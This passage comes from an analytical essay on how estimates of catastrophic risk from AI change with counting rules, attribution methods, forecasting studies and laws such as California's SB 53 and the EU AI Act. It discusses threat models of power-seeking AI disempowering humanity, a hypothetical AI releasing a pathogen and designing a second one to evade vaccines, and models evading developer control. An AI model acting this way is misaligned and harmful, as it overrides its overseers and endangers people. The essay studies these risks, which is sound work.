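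The essay notes that its total is close to the 12% existential risk implied by Metaculus forecasts. This is weak support, because the essay's own calculation starts from the same forecasts. The essay's total also assumes AGI by 2070, while the 12% doesn't, and adjusting the 12% in the same way would raise it to about 18%. Replacing the old AI share of 46% with the 25% from June 2026, and changing nothing else, lowers the essay's 11.7% to about 6.4%.

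### Severity and time horizon

Published figures differ partly because of attribution, but also because of how bad an outcome must be to count and what period the figures cover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that helps to separate these effects. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read each other's arguments and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

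The main question was about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition was narrower than Ord's because it excluded futures in which AI systems take control but people live on in large numbers. One participant lowered their forecast after thinking more about takeovers that don't quickly lead to extinction, which they gave a 10% chance.

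Another survey asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10 in the typical country. The median answers were as follows.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Any of the wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
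| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Including less severe outcomes removes most of the disagreement, and the longer horizon removes most of what is left. Much of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from futures in which people survive but live badly. They gave a 4% chance that this would happen mainly because humans misused AI and a 2.5% chance that it would happen without human intent, but only a 1% chance of losing half the population.

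In the same survey, the counting rule explains little of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, 3% that it would do so by accident or as a side effect, and 0.5% that humans would use it to cause extinction on purpose. Counting misuse therefore raises their total from 15% to 15.5%. The sceptics' figures were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, so counting misuse doubles their total from 0.03% to 0.06%. These totals are approximate because they add medians, but the concerned group's is hundreds of times higher whether or not misuse counts.

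Attribution might matter more for a less complete disaster. The concerned group gave a 5% chance to the loss of half the population, but the survey did not separate misuse from other causes of that outcome. The survey also covered only AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which excludes an attacker using a less capable chatbot.

Some of the concerned group's AI risk could also count as war risk. At the start of the project, their median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI was 25%. They said this would rise to 40% if major powers fought a declared war for at least a year before 2030, an event to which they gave an 11.5% chance. Those numbers imply a risk of about 23% without the war:

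$$\frac{0.25 - 0.115 \times 0.40}{1 - 0.115} \approx 0.23$$

By the subtraction Ord uses for risk factors, such a war contributes about 2 points to the group's figure for AI.

### What a recent p(doom) figure counts

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, a question about p(doom). The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question covers both extinction and a similarly permanent loss of human power, so an outcome can count even if nobody dies. It sets no deadline and requires only that "future AI advances" cause the outcome, which is broad enough to include an attack like case A.

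The models' median answer was 10%. They also had to choose the most likely primary cause, and they chose loss of control in 88% of their answers. They chose competitive pressure, a category that includes accidents in automated warfare, in another 10%. They almost never chose malicious use, the category for AI-enabled bioterrorism.

The models picked a single cause and didn't divide the probability among causes, so the 88% for loss of control is compatible with misuse making up a large share of the risk. A model that gave loss of control 40% of the risk and malicious use 30% would pick loss of control every time. Counting only loss of control could therefore lower the 10% to well below 9%. The answers are also poor evidence about the actual risk. Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

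When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Quoting the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the headline figure, a larger change than any between the three rules in the invented example. The format of a question can change the figure even more. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a public survey connected with the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

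### Forecasts with and without AI capabilities

A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble of categorising disasters by estimating the chance of the same disaster under different assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any special assumption and then assuming that language models had reached one of 13 levels of capability by early 2026.

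The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

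If the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is taken at face value, AI would be a but-for cause of four-fifths of these epidemics. A rule that counts only epidemics in which an AI system was the acting party would attribute none of them to AI, provided that humans released the pathogens. The counting rule has a far larger effect here than in any of the extinction forecasts.

The difference between the 0.3% forecast and the one that assumes a high AI test score may not show how much risk AI adds. The 0.3% already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by 2028, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. The other forecast may be higher partly for reasons besides AI's effect, because someone who learns that AI has become good at virology may also conclude that biotechnology in general is advancing faster, and raise the estimate for that reason.

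Later forecasts also did not follow the pattern. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were a good guide, estimates should have moved towards 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts in which the median was again 0.3%. The participants were different, but the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider, since it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

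The later survey accompanied a randomised trial, which is close to a laboratory but-for test. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, including some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Of the novices without models, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those with models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without models and 27% with them. After seeing the results, the forecasters who responded a second time lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

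The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Parry and colleagues therefore asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% in that case, compared with 0.3% if AI still made no large difference. On those figures, AI would be a but-for cause of a little over half of the outbreaks, though most would presumably be far smaller than the catastrophes in the tournament. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 8,000 times the study's threshold of 100,000 deaths.

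## Which counting rule should be used?

The right counting rule depends on how the figure will be used. Someone choosing a research problem may want to know how much of the danger comes from AI systems that escape human control. A company deciding whether to release a model should care about every death the release would lead to, whether a person or an AI system does the killing.

### Counting only loss of control

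Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses an especially narrow rule. He estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems with flawed objectives will seek power over people and permanently disempower more or less all of humanity. He put the chance at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later. The pandemic in case D would not count if the survivors regained control. He calls this "a very specific type of worry" and acknowledges that AI could lead to existential catastrophe in other ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has the same scope.

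Carlsmith separates this danger from others because a power-seeking AI system would work against anyone who tried to stop it. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He grants that pathogens are a closer analogy, since they are good at replicating, but they can't plan. So cases A and D differ even if the same virus escapes in both. The police can arrest the attacker in A, while the AI system in D may already be designing a second virus to get around the vaccine for the first.

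Different dangers may also need different remedies. Carlsmith leaves aside what people should do about the risk, but his argument suggests this. Research on giving AI systems the right objectives would do little to stop an attacker whose downloaded model does exactly what he asks.

The main objection to the narrow rule is that it leaves out deaths that safer AI would have prevented. If a developer could have trained its model to refuse the attacker in case A, those deaths are a reason to train it better, even though no one lost control of the model. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* places about half of the existential risk from AI outside loss of control and urges Open Philanthropy to fund work on that half. It suggests giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and regulating the use of AI in biological research that could also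 produce weapons.

A defender of the narrow rule can reply that lengthening decision times is nuclear policy and would be a good idea even without AI. This reply is fair for launch decisions but weaker for biology, where some of the most useful measures are restrictions on AI models, which only their developers or AI regulators can impose.

A figure for one type of risk is also easy to mistake for a total. The same essay says its 11.7% for all existential catastrophes related to AGI "compares well" with Carlsmith's figure of more than 10%, but his figure covers only power-seeking, for which the essay's own model gives less than 5%. The essay also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, while Carlsmith gave only a 65% chance that the systems he worries about would be feasible by then. Dividing his 10% by 0.65 to adjust for this gives about 15%, at least three times the essay's figure for power-seeking.

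### Counting everything that needed AI

The but-for rule fits decisions about whether to build or release an AI system, because it counts the catastrophes that would not happen without the system. The harm to victims is the same whether a person or a machine releases the weapon. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as an AI risk while listing the acting party as human. Chin treats the model's ability to help make a weapon as the hazard, and the weapon's release as the event that follows.

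The rule has to specify which AI models to imagine removing, because an attacker without access to one model may be able to switch to a rival product. If five companies offer equally helpful models, a regulator who applied the rule to one model at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing all five would have stopped the attack.

Remote causes are another difficulty. Chin's list includes geopolitical risk, and a but-for rule without limits would also count case C, the war over AI in which no AI system takes part. One answer is to set a cut-off, such as the one-year limit in the tournament's nuclear question. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it can be chosen partly to suit the decision being made. A government deciding whether to race another country for the lead in AI should consider case C, though a company releasing a slightly better chatbot can probably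 ignore it.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Critics also object that the but-for rule counts the same catastrophe several times. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use an invented example with these rates of lung cancer:

| Exposure | Cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 5 |
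| Smoking only | 10 |
| Both | 35 |

In an example with 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, 35 develop lung cancer. If none of them had smoked, there would have been 5 cases, so smoking accounts for 30 of the 35, or 86%. Without asbestos there would have been 10, so asbestos accounts for 25, or 71%. (The paper prints 61%, apparently by mistake.) The shares add up to 157% because 21 of the cancers needed both exposures and are counted twice. Removing both exposures would prevent 34 cases, not the 55 you get by adding 30 and 25.

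A more extreme example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, notes that it can correctly be called both 100% genetic and 100% environmental, because the disability requires both a faulty gene and a substance in the diet. Likewise, if the attack in case A needed both the attacker and the AI system, it can correctly be called 100% attributable to each.

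Each share is correct on its own, but the shares can't be added up or subtracted from 100%. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) warns against both: if two causes account for 50% and 30% of deaths, it doesn't follow that 20% have some other explanation.

Warnings may not be enough, though. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. Its best estimates happened to add up to 97%. They cautioned readers against adding the figures, but Krieger reports that scientists and journalists went on treating them as parts of a whole. A 1985 version of the table gave the total as "200 or more". A forecasting site that used the but-for rule could likewise print a total above 100% and explain why beside it.

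### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that do add up. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average of the increases it brings. In the lung cancer example, smoking adds 9 cases if it comes first and 30 if it comes after asbestos, so its share is

$$\frac{(10-1)+(35-5)}{2}=19.5$$

The same calculation gives asbestos 14.5 cases. With the 1 case that would have happened anyway, the total is 35. Applied to the invented forecast in the previous section, the method reduces AI's share from 6 percentage points to 4.5, and the categories add up to the true total of 12 instead of 15.

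But the new figure no longer measures how much catastrophe removing AI would prevent, which is what made the but-for rule useful. In that example, removing AI would still prevent 6 points. The shares also depend on how many causes someone lists. In the earlier example of an attack that kills 900 million people, the attacker and the AI system are each assigned 450 million deaths. If someone adds the company that sold the DNA, which the attack also needed, each of the three is assigned 300 million. The AI system's share falls by a third, although its part in the attack hasn't changed.

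With seven causes, the method would also require a forecaster to estimate the risk for all 128 combinations of present and absent causes, including odd ones such as a world with advanced AI but no biotechnology. Shapley values make sense for a table whose entries have to add up to the total, but they are a poor guide to what a safety measure would achieve.

### Leaving out attribution

Conditional forecasts like those in the 2025 study of biological risk avoid these arguments. Estimates of AI's net effect also avoid them. These estimates include the reduction in risk from better vaccines and more reliable warnings, which a count of the catastrophes AI helped to cause leaves out.

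Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* separates "excess" cases from "etiologic" cases, a broader count of the cases that an exposure causes. Timing is one reason the two can differ. Suppose AI lets an attacker strike in 2031 instead of 2034. AI helped to cause the attack, but it had no net effect on the number of attacks by 2100.

The world without AI is hard to describe. Epidemiologists can compare smokers with nonsmokers, but nobody can observe a 2040 in which AI was never invented. It's also unclear what that world would lack. It might have no chatbots but still have the protein-shape prediction software that helps vaccine designers.

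Comparing two policies that someone could choose, as the 2025 study did with and without safeguards, is easier than forecasting a world without AI. It is also more useful to a regulator, but it doesn't produce a single figure for "the risk from AI".

A net figure can also hide large harms behind large benefits. If AI adds 5 percentage points of risk from pandemics and removes 5 points of risk from nuclear war by improving warning systems, its net effect is zero. Yet a developer might be able to withhold help with pathogens and keep the better warning systems, which would reduce the total risk by 5 points.

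Better data on the totals would not necessarily reveal such effects. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people and two exposures. In one version, either exposure makes the first person ill, but the second falls ill only with both. In the other, each person is sensitive to a different exposure. In both versions, either exposure alone produces one case and the two together produce two, so the totals don't show whether the exposures ever acted jointly. To know what AI contributes, one therefore has to study how catastrophes could come about as well as the overall risk.

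### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to settle some of these questions, at least for their own purposes. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers of the largest models to assess and report on catastrophic risks. It covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

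- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Case A fits the first description. The attacker's own decision doesn't take the case outside the law, since the weapons clause is about a model helping someone. "Materially contribute" also seems looser than a but-for test, because help can be important without being indispensable. But the law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind chatbots. A developer can therefore point to a textbook with the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot.

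Case D fits the third description. Case B probably falls outside all three, because a false alarm isn't expert help with a weapon and the officers are supervising the system. If the officers are American, the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government could also apply. Case C doesn't qualify, because no model is involved.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition almost word for word, so it treats a human attacker the same way California's does. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

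The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or certain other harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as a but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have, without the incident or malfunction. In one example, a doctor harms a patient after an AI system misreads a scan. The doctor's decision doesn't stop the harm from counting, which suggests that the officers' decision in case B wouldn't either, though this is only an analogy because the Act exempts purely military systems. Deliberate misuse counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, but harm from unexpected use does not.

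That guidance applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives December 2027 as the earliest start for the reporting duty. The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, including how anyone got around the model's safeguards. The Code also lists enabling biological or nuclear attacks alongside loss of control. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into helping, its developer is therefore still committed to reporting the incident.

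These rules cover assessment and reporting, so they can be broad. Developers who follow the Code report a death even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophic harm "caused by" a model, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It has no clause about an attacker who intervenes, so a court would probably have to decide whether the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. For models that anyone can download, the bill covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm for five years after release, which could well include attacks like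 case A. It exempts ordinary users from liability under the bill, but an attacker would still face other laws.

The bill also uses both ways of counting shared causes. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim can seek full compensation from any of them, just as but-for counting attributes all the deaths to each cause. The developers can then divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed, which is closer to a Shapley value.

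A good liability rule can still be a bad rule for forecasts. Courts may excuse a developer if nobody could have foreseen how an attacker would use its model, even though the attack kills just as many people. Legislators may also exclude some harms for reasons unrelated to how likely they are, as California does with lawful federal activity. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, AI models cannot bear legal responsibility, so the developer is liable even in case D. Under that rule, a forecaster who counted only harms for which an AI system was legally responsible would have to put the risk from AI at zero.
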